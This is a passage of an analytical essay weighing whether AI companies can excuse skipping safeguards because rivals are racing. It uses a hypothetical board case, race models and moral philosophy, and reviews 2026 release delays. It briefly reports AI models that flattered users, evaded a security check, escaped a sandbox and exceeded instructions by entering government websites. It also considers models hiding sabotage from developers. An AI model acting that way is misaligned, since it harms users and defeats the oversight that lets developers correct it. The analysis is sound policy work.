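But the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people who thought ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital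 and three died. Not all the cases can be traced to one version of the model, but they show how much harm a developer can miss while fixing a more embarrassing problem. OpenAI did not replace the default model with a safer one until August.

The episode also does little to show that OpenAI needed a full release to learn about the problem, since its own staff had noticed it and a suitable test was available. Even after learning the lesson, the company was under pressure to disregard it. By October, the head of ChatGPT was warning employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and a memo linked to the warning set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

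### When learning by release works

OpenAI could fix the April update quickly because anyone could see the flattery and the company could switch the model off for everyone at once. Most of the harm from those few days was limited. The argument for early release depends on failures being easy to see, quick to stop and limited in harm, and on someone acting on what they learn. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly argues that other safety-critical fields stay safe by keeping ways to report, contest and recover from mistakes. Without incident reports and independent scrutiny, an organisation can come to treat its failures as normal.

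Reversibility matters most, because a lesson is worth little if it comes from a disaster that nobody can undo. Suppose early release has a chance c of causing such a disaster. If it doesn't, what people learn lowers the chance of a later disaster from L to M. The total chance with early release is

c + (1 − c) × M

and early release is safer only if this is below L. If L is 10%, M is 8% and c is 1%, the total is about 8.9%, so releasing early is better. If c is 3%, the total is about 10.8%, and it would have been safer to wait. The break-even value of c is about 2.2%.

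These numbers are invented too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the pace of AI development, notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The calculation also favours early release, because it assumes that a company learns nothing if it waits. Larkfield would still learn from use if it waited, but four months later and with the filter running.

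### The harms that frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) singles out risks for which this argument is weak. Under it, OpenAI tracks a dangerous ability only if the risk meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Rolling back the model would come too late to prevent instantaneous harm and would not repair irremediable harm.

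Help with weapons also fails the test of visibility, because someone who gets useful advice on making a pathogen will not complain about it online, and the developer may not find out until there is an attack. Withdrawing the model would not remove what that person had already learned.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are even harder to recall. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without its developer's permission, so theft or a leak can make even a cautious release permanent. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers first and publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* records that the weights leaked 12 days after the first release.

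Sabotage by a model raises a different problem, because the model might hide the evidence. In one of the July 2026 incidents, OpenAI's model evaded a security check but openly said what it was doing, which made the failure much easier to study. A model that concealed its intentions could look safe in use for months. Lessons from weaker models may also not apply to stronger ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that some safety techniques may fail above a certain level of ability or when ability jumps suddenly. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

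Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly reply that a developer can limit who gets access and still learn most of what it would from a wider release. OpenAI said in its 2025 statement that it might restrict a riskier model to trusted users or controlled settings, or release tools the model had made instead of the model itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral board to choose who gets early access, so that testers need not fear losing it if they report something embarrassing.

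Giving access to a few hundred vetted scientists can't show how millions of strangers will behave or how schools and courts will adapt. The April 2025 update passed its trial with a small group of users, although better measurements would probably have caught the problem. But for weapons, much of what limited access misses is what real attackers would do, and a company should not want to learn that by giving attackers the model.

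If limited access cut the immediate risk in the earlier calculation from 1% to 0.2% but yielded only three-quarters of the learning, M would be 8.5% and the total risk would be about 8.7%, slightly lower than the 8.9% for full release. The reply therefore defends iterative deployment as a policy, but it doesn't justify directors' choosing a full release without trying anything smaller.

### What would count against calling a release a learning step

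People learn something from almost any product, so a director can call almost any release a learning step. That description is meaningful only if the company could have seen a result that counted against further release. OpenAI published its findings on GPT-2 and said that one of them, the small rise in credibility, made it more willing to release the full model, so a large rise would presumably have made it less willing.

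Larkfield's minutes would be more convincing if they recorded a question, the data that would answer it and a result that would make the company withdraw the model. It would count against the directors if the company had no such plan, if it could have answered the question with a few vetted customers, or if it later found serious failures and released its next model on schedule without changing anything.

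It is hard to think of a question that would have justified leaving out the filter. Larkfield already knew that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that ability is what put the model over the threshold. If the directors wanted to find out how many people would ask for such help, they could have counted the requests with the filter switched on.

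## The case that rivals' conduct does not justify the risk

Larkfield's directors say that a dangerous ability was already on sale, and that the public was better off getting it from them than from Brannock. Arms dealers have long made a similar argument about weapons, and philosophers have debated it since the 1970s.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973; reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist replies that the work will go on regardless,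 and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster.

If only consequences matter, George should take the job, since his family gets an income and the weapons arrive later. Williams objected that utilitarians find this answer obvious, though he did not insist it was wrong. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) divides his complaint in two. Utilitarianism makes George responsible for what other people do, and it requires him to think in a way that would make him lose his integrity, because he would have to set aside his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans made that useful.

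J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the other half of the book, gives the consequentialist reply. He accuses people of "rule worship" if they keep a generally useful rule when breaking it would do more good. If the rule's only purpose was human happiness, he sees no reason to follow it at happiness's expense. Larkfield's directors could say nearly the same about their framework. But Smart also reports the philosopher David Lyons's argument that an exception which really does the most good is evidence that the rule should be modified to allow it. A board that took this argument seriously would write the exception into its framework and publish it, rather than break the framework once at a time when it stood to gain.

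Williams's argument is more useful to someone suing Anthropic than to someone suing OpenAI. Anthropic's purpose requires responsible development, and a rival's carelessness does not make Anthropic's own conduct responsible. OpenAI's purpose specifies only a result, so it fits better with Smart's view that actions should be judged by their consequences.

George can at least say that he would do the work less harmfully than whoever would replace him. Many people in his position say only that their refusal would make no difference. Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every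 bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he harmed nobody. Yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total. By this reasoning, a company that adds slightly to a danger created by many companies is responsible for its share.

A consequentialist can accept all of this and still defend Larkfield. Each bandit takes beans that would otherwise have stayed in the bowls. But if another bandit were waiting to eat whatever the first hundred left, one bandit's holding back would not save anyone's lunch.

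Derek Parfit dealt with that kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, so neither seems responsible for his death. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. He held responsible the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here includes both shooters. If either company's model could give a terrorist the help he needs, Larkfield and Brannock also belong to such a group.

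The best reply is that Parfit's test covers what the two companies should do together, but Larkfield's directors control only one of them, and Brannock's model was already out when the directors voted. The directors also claim that their release made things better, which neither shooter can say. That claim is harder to defend for Larkfield than for George, because without its filter Larkfield's model may be no safer than Brannock's on biological weapons.

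### When every company accepts the argument

Smart treated separately the cases in which what each person should do depends on what the other does. AI companies are in this position.

Suppose Larkfield and Brannock are equally careful and equally likely to lead, but each believes the risk of catastrophe would be 15 percentage points higher if the other led. Skipping a safeguard adds 2 points to the risk, raises a company's chance of leading by 20 points and lowers the other's by the same amount. Each company estimates that skipping the safeguard would reduce the total risk, because the better chance of leading removes 3 points (a fifth of 15) and skipping adds only 2. If both skip it, each still has a 50% chance of leading, and the risk is 4 points higher than if both had kept it.

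Neither company made an arithmetic mistake, and each could show a court good evidence that its rival was cutting corners. If one company really were much safer than the other, its breach might have been worthwhile, but each believed it was the much safer one.

Even honest and competent developers will differ about what is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. It also cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. This finding supports the directors as well as their critics, since one company's restraint won't stop 72 programmes.

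### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition could reduce safety when *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

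A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others choose. Start with teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things happen:

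- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
- It already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*, so it loses *ε*/*n*.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or complete safety if the formula comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety because a team with many rivals rarely expects to win, and so rarely expects to suffer from its own recklessness. With *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, two teams would choose complete safety. Five teams would each choose 0.4, and the chance of disaster would be 60%.

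If every team can see how capable the others are, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose it leads the second team by 0.3, with *e* still at 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by going just below 0.2. The second team would accept the resulting chance of disaster, just over 80%, because it thinks a rival's success is worth nothing. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, so that the second team could overtake it only by abandoning every precaution and guaranteeing a disaster. The leader wins, but with a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

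The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Larkfield's directors were in something like the bottom row when they voted, since Brannock's launch had just shown them how close Brannock was. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a similar position by having anonymous pairs play rival companies over at least five rounds, developing their technology either safely or unsafely. Falling behind led players to choose the unsafe option. The players risked no real disaster, but employees describe the same pressure. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every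 frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging.

The enmity term poses a particular problem for the competitive-necessity argument. Halving *e* would lead the five uninformed teams to raise their safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. A company that comes to believe a rival's success would be terrible raises its own *e*. If its rivals reason the same way, the belief helps to create the danger that the company cites to justify its conduct.

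The model assumes that there is only one prize, that only the winner's safety matters, and that every team feels the same enmity. It includes no customers or recruits who prefer a careful team, so it cannot represent a race to the top. It also cannot represent a rival that is careless by temperament, as Larkfield alleges Brannock is. Armstrong and colleagues also found exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats a large field.

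Later work has changed some of these assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets companies respond to each other during the race, and assumes that they see a rival's private progress only after a delay. In the unpublished paper *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up at very low levels of safety, because they would all do better by other means, such as agreeing to publish safety research or drawing lots to decide who drops out. His argument requires companies to look for such a deal.

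How much speed a company gains by cutting corners also matters. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and that Boeing's managers played down a known flaw in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Both are still among the largest companies in their industries.

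### The people who never agreed

Larkfield's and Brannock's customers accepted the companies' terms of service, but the people a biological attack would kill agreed to neither. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but Häggström points out that the driver at least asked. He says Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might put at risk.

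Häggström admits that consent is hard to apply as a standard to a whole society. If everyone had a veto, no large project would go ahead, but without one, some people would face risks they never accepted. He concludes that AI companies instead need democratic approval from well-informed voters, in elections where AI risk is a central issue.

William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, proposes principles that a board could apply sooner. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he says that decisions with a chance of disaster should have the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and that nobody should impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He suggests that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, though ten times might be, because the calculations could easily be wrong. The company in the earlier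 illustration, which removed five points of risk by taking part and added three by speeding everyone up, would clearly fail this very demanding test.

Developers can answer that delay also harms people who never agreed to it. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He accepts that society must have a say in how people use AI, and proposes slower progress partly to give the public time to deliberate. Directors could add that Brannock did not ask for anyone's consent either, and that people already exposed to its model might welcome anything that lowered the total risk.

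This is a serious answer to anyone who wants to stop AI altogether. It is a weaker defence of Larkfield, which was deciding whether to make the public wait four months for a filter. Few patients would lose a cure because of that delay, and the company could have let vetted medical researchers use the model in the meantime.

### Who decides that the risk is necessary

Saunders defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for other people, on the grounds that the world is better off if you win. Almost anyone in a race can believe this about themselves, and the people at an AI company who judge whether it is true usually gain money and influence if they decide that it is. Saunders therefore wants people without this conflict of interest involved in the decision. He adds that people who have spent years building something and trying to make it safe also find it hard to think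 critically about how it might go wrong.

Saunders's worry came from the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. He was disturbed that the first version did not say whether the company would release a model it had rated "critical", meaning it could endanger humanity as a whole. A senior executive asked him, roughly, whether he couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to release one. The executive wanted to allow the exception that Larkfield's directors later used. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such models until OpenAI had reduced the risk, and he credits the company with making that commitment.

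Karpf makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. He thinks the AI industry should not police itself, and notes that Amodei was calling for the race to slow down while his own company was winning it and preparing to sell shares.

A motive does not show that an argument is false. A surgeon who earns more by operating may still be right that a patient needs an operation. But the motive is a good reason to get a second opinion, especially when outsiders can't easily check the facts. Anthropic's answer is partly its record of decisions that cost it money, and partly its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. It has also begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. According to Amodei, they will check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models behave as intended. They could tell the public that Anthropic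 had breached its safety framework, but Amodei does not give them the job of judging whether competition had made the breach necessary.

### The critics of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It calls on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

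The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said the signatories disagree about almost everything but all see a threat in a company that has talked itself into equating its own power with everyone's good. The organisers also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

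In its statement, the coalition mainly objects to hypocrisy and concentrated power. It doesn't try to show that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes a catastrophe more likely, because a coalition this broad can't agree on how dangerous AI is. It concedes that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic because no other company emphasizes its safety as much.

Anthropic has answered each of the three charges elsewhere. On self-improving AI, Amodei proposed in his November essay a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The company defends dropping its commitments with its warning about who would set the pace if it paused alone. On lobbying, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded in October to criticism of the leaked draft bill. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's proposals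 might look like as legislation, and that the draft did not include everything it hoped would become law. Mowshowitz (2026) countered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that if Anthropic was willing to offer such a weak bill as a starting point, it would probably be content with a compromise that he considers unacceptable.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, signed the statement and published a narrower argument the next day. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he says he is not sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power "to *change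 the circumstances*".

If the race forces Larkfield to do something dangerous, then the race is the problem, and a company devoted to humanity's benefit should be trying to end it. Directors will find this argument harder to dismiss because it starts from their own premise. Soares doubts that Anthropic is trying hard enough. He says that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. The book's online companion says that a company which feels forced to race should be "begging world leaders" to stop it.

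Amodei can point to two essays calling for slower progress, a proposed law and his plan for joint limits. Most chief executives have done much less to restrain their own industry. But he opposes a pause, which is what Soares most wants from governments. Amodei's essays suggest that he accepts some duty to change the circumstances, but he and Soares disagree about how much change is needed. Larkfield's minutes, by contrast, record no contact with Brannock or a regulator.

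### How much a good reason to race can excuse

George's reason for taking the job was that he would work with less zeal than the other chemist. Suppose he then matched the other man's pace for fear of being replaced. His family would still have its income, but nobody else would have reason to be glad the laboratory had hired him. Larkfield's case for competing with Brannock likewise rests on its better protections, and Larkfield gave up the most relevant one to keep competing.

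Supporters and critics of the frontier strategy could agree that some conditions should make a developer stop. Amodei calls building AI too fast "reckless" and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Saunders allows that racing can sometimes be right, but he asks racers to write down in advance what would make them stop, and to keep checking whether the race is as close as they think. His model is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the project to build the atomic bomb once it was clear that Hitler would not get one.

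A company might also say that it is racing to gain a lead and will later use that time to work on safety. It should know how large a lead it needs and whether it is likely to get one. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) believes this is Anthropic's real plan and expects the company to end up with less than a month for that work.

The risks of separate decisions also add up. Häggström discusses someone who would accept a 2% chance of human extinction in exchange for the benefits of AI. If companies applied that limit to each new model separately, and each model carried the full 2%, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Larkfield's directors compared one release with one rival's launch. Brannock will launch something else in a few months, and if the board considers only that comparison, it can justify another release with the same reasoning.

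## What the record shows about the cost of holding back

Larkfield's directors feared that a four-month wait would make the company lose its place among the leaders. We can compare that fear with what happened in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both kept strong models off the market for weeks or months. These cases are better evidence than a guess made in the week of a rival's launch, though there are only a few of them and we can't know what would have happened without the delays.

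### Anthropic's delay and forced withdrawal

The case most like Larkfield's is Anthropic's delay of its Mythos-class models. Constantin reports that Anthropic first had the models in February 2026 but held off general release until June while it strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners in cyber defence. Anthropic waited about as long as Larkfield would have, for much the same reason.

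Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In a letter in Anthropic's prospectus, quoted by Gadinis (2026), the founders describe "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Both statements come from people who wanted credit for the sacrifice. But Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

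Anthropic lost some of its lead but remained one of the top AI companies. By mid-September, Karpf described it as "currently winning that AI race", with two profitable quarters in a row.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Karpf's description dates from eleven weeks later, so the withdrawal does not seem to have done lasting damage. But the models were unavailable for only nineteen days, and customers will put up with more if they expect a product to come back.

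These cases suggest that a leading company can go without its best product for a while and keep its lead. They are less informative about Larkfield, which had no lead because Brannock launched a comparable model in the week of the vote.

The Mythos delay also gives Larkfield's directors some support, because holding back a dangerous ability did not stop another developer from building it. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. But even a temporary delay can be worthwhile. By October, about eight months had passed since Anthropic first had Mythos, and for roughly half of that time its partners in cyber defence had been among the few people who could use it.

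### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI is a better comparison in one respect, because it held back while a rival was arguably ahead. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers train and test a model. Two days later, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that the company was also slowing releases.

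On 28 September OpenAI said it would delay GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said this version "didn't quite meet the bar". The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

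Constantin reports that OpenAI later said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". In mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving a flagship model, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ranked the new model second overall in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Even before the September pause, Karpf had described Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game, so OpenAI did not obviously lose a lead by delaying.

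A ranking of models is a poor guide to revenue, and customers who left in October may not have returned in November. OpenAI may also have had less to lose than most companies. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its existing Astra model had left it short of computing power. A company turning customers away loses less by delaying its next product than one with capacity to spare.

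The record is also subject to a selection effect. Apart from the forced withdrawal, each company chose when to hold back, and may have done so only when it thought this would not seriously weaken its position. A weaker company might have lost its place by doing the same. The record therefore counts against a general claim that careful developers cannot delay, but a board could still show that its own company was in a worse position than Anthropic or OpenAI.

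### How far a rival moves in four months

We can estimate how far a company could fall behind, at most, during a delay by measuring how far the field advances while that company makes no progress. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

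Four months is 4 ÷ 3.6, or about 1.1 doublings. If Brannock's best model could handle ten-hour tasks when Larkfield's directors voted, and Brannock kept up with the trend, its best model four months later would handle tasks of nearly 22 hours. The same arithmetic gives smaller numbers for the shorter delays of 2026:

| Delay | Length | Growth in the time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's forced withdrawal | 19 days | about 13% |
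| From OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to its release of GPT-6.2 Astra | about 7 weeks | about 36% |
| Anthropic's delay of Mythos, or Larkfield's filter | about 4 months | about 116% |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Even at the slow end of that range, the horizon would still double within four months. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one kind of error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out a bias in the doubling time, which would arise if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

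Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't necessarily make it twice as useful. The trend is clearest on tasks that a computer can mark, such as coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that METR's staff asked models to invent evaluations and found none of them useful. If deciding what to research next still depends on human judgement, a rival whose model has a longer time horizon may not extend its lead as fast as the doubling suggests.

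This figure is a weak defence of Larkfield mainly because a company can keep developing its models while it delays a release. Anthropic had its Mythos models from February and could work with them, and on their successors, while the public waited. Its delay is therefore much stronger evidence about whether a company can keep its place without selling a model than about whether it can do so without building one. The doubling time gives Amodei good reason to worry that a company that stopped building would fall behind. Larkfield's breach was a release, so that worry helps its directors only if lost sales would have slowed their research.

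OpenAI's pauses in training came closer to testing whether it needed to build. But OpenAI was selling a new flagship model within two months of the September pause, so the pauses were either brief or limited to some of its work.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that it moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects including alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is worth about 30% on METR's trend, if Anthropic makes no other progress in that time. This is a clearer test of whether holding back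 loses ground, but we will not know the result for some months.

### Whether rivals copy caution or laxity

A careful company does more good at the frontier if its rivals copy its good practices, and less if they also copy its bad ones. Safety frameworks are still the best example of rivals copying a cautious practice. Gadinis notes that two rivals followed Anthropic's framework with their own within months. No law required them to, so Anthropic's example probably mattered. It is harder to credit Anthropic with later frameworks, because governments had begun asking for them at the Seoul summit and California eventually made them compulsory.

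Amodei might reply that Anthropic's work on SB 53 also helped bring about the compulsion. In his November essay, he said that any federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Yet one of Calvin's complaints was that the draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthropic does support state rules, but a rival looking for an example would have received mixed signals.

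In the autumn of 2026, companies copied each other faster. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded outside evaluators. Within two weeks, several important AI companies had promised such access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discussed how to make it useful. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

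In late November OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text during pretraining, which companies usually keep secret. On 4 December Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and described this as responding in kind.

On that occasion, Anthropic followed OpenAI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that if a company in second place can spread good practices, as Amodei admits, it needs a better reason to race for first. He also thinks that leading the field draws rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, the better practices are still far from good enough.

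Mowshowitz has a smaller doubt about the recruiting mechanism. People who want a job at Anthropic know that it looks for recruits who share its values, so they may exaggerate how much a safety practice influenced them. Other companies might then adopt the practice because of a false impression. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway, but the possible exaggeration means that what recruits tell the companies they turned down is weak evidence of what the recruits wanted.

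Rivals seem less eager to copy safeguards that annoy customers. Amodei said that Anthropic's protections against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. This is the opposite of what we would expect from a race to the top, and Larkfield's filter is the same kind of safeguard. A filter that sometimes refuses honest scientists can lose a company sales every day, while publishing a framework or a graph costs relatively little. Larkfield's directors could fairly say that Brannock was unlikely to copy their filter, but that would weaken the case for Larkfield being at the frontier, since its good example was supposed to be one of the benefits.

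Lax practices have spread too. Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework for regulators alongside its main one, and that the second contains no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defends the document as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI published its own second framework in May 2026, though its lawyers may have thought of this independently, since both companies had to comply with the same new laws. Competitor clauses, which make a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do, have also appeared in both companies' main frameworks.

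It is harder to tell whether companies copy each other when they shorten safety tests, because outsiders rarely see the schedules. Benton's statement that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety is consistent with such copying, but it is one former employee's judgement and does not show who copied whom.

A developer that skips a safeguard may lead its rivals to do the same. The record also doesn't show that a careful company must lead the field before others imitate it.

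### Whether joint restraint was available

Directors who plead necessity also have to explain why they and their rivals could not have slowed down together. That question became much harder to avoid in 2026. Constantin mentions a call in July by 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies. On 9 September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, described OpenAI as wanting someone to intervene. Two days later, Siddiqui reported that Altman had told staff he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though he also noted that they might struggle to agree. Later that month, Altman urged the UN Security Council to have countries adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

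In his first essay on pacing, published the same month, Amodei wrote that limits on the pace of progress require "industry-wide coordination", and that some of the most useful kinds are legally difficult and will need government support. Agreements between competitors to hold back their products can break antitrust law, so a board can't always negotiate a delay directly with a rival. It can still ask the government for permission, publish the terms on which it would slow down, or invite other companies to make the same promise separately.

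Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested something like the last option in November. Each laboratory could adopt "common limits" on its own and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in their proposal of 30 November, arguing that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid being left behind. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

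Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later that he was eager to work on shared measures. But he argued that basing a limit on perplexity has three drawbacks: perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and a cap would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and behave as assistants.

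Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. He estimated that, among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best ones did. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, capping perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large slowdown. At half speed, a company that expected to have one year to work on safety before models reached some dangerous level of ability would have about two years.

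Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way for companies to check that their rivals have slowed down. Each company would log everything it runs on its chips, so that auditors could see how much computing power goes to making models more capable. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20% under a slowdown, and serving customers takes up 51%. They admit that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown and that companies would be under pressure to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

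Their example separates advancing models from selling them, which Larkfield's minutes treated as one thing. A company could do much less to advance its models and still sell the ones it had, with whatever safeguards they needed. Joint restraint of this kind would cost each company less revenue than a ban on sales, which makes it easier to agree to.

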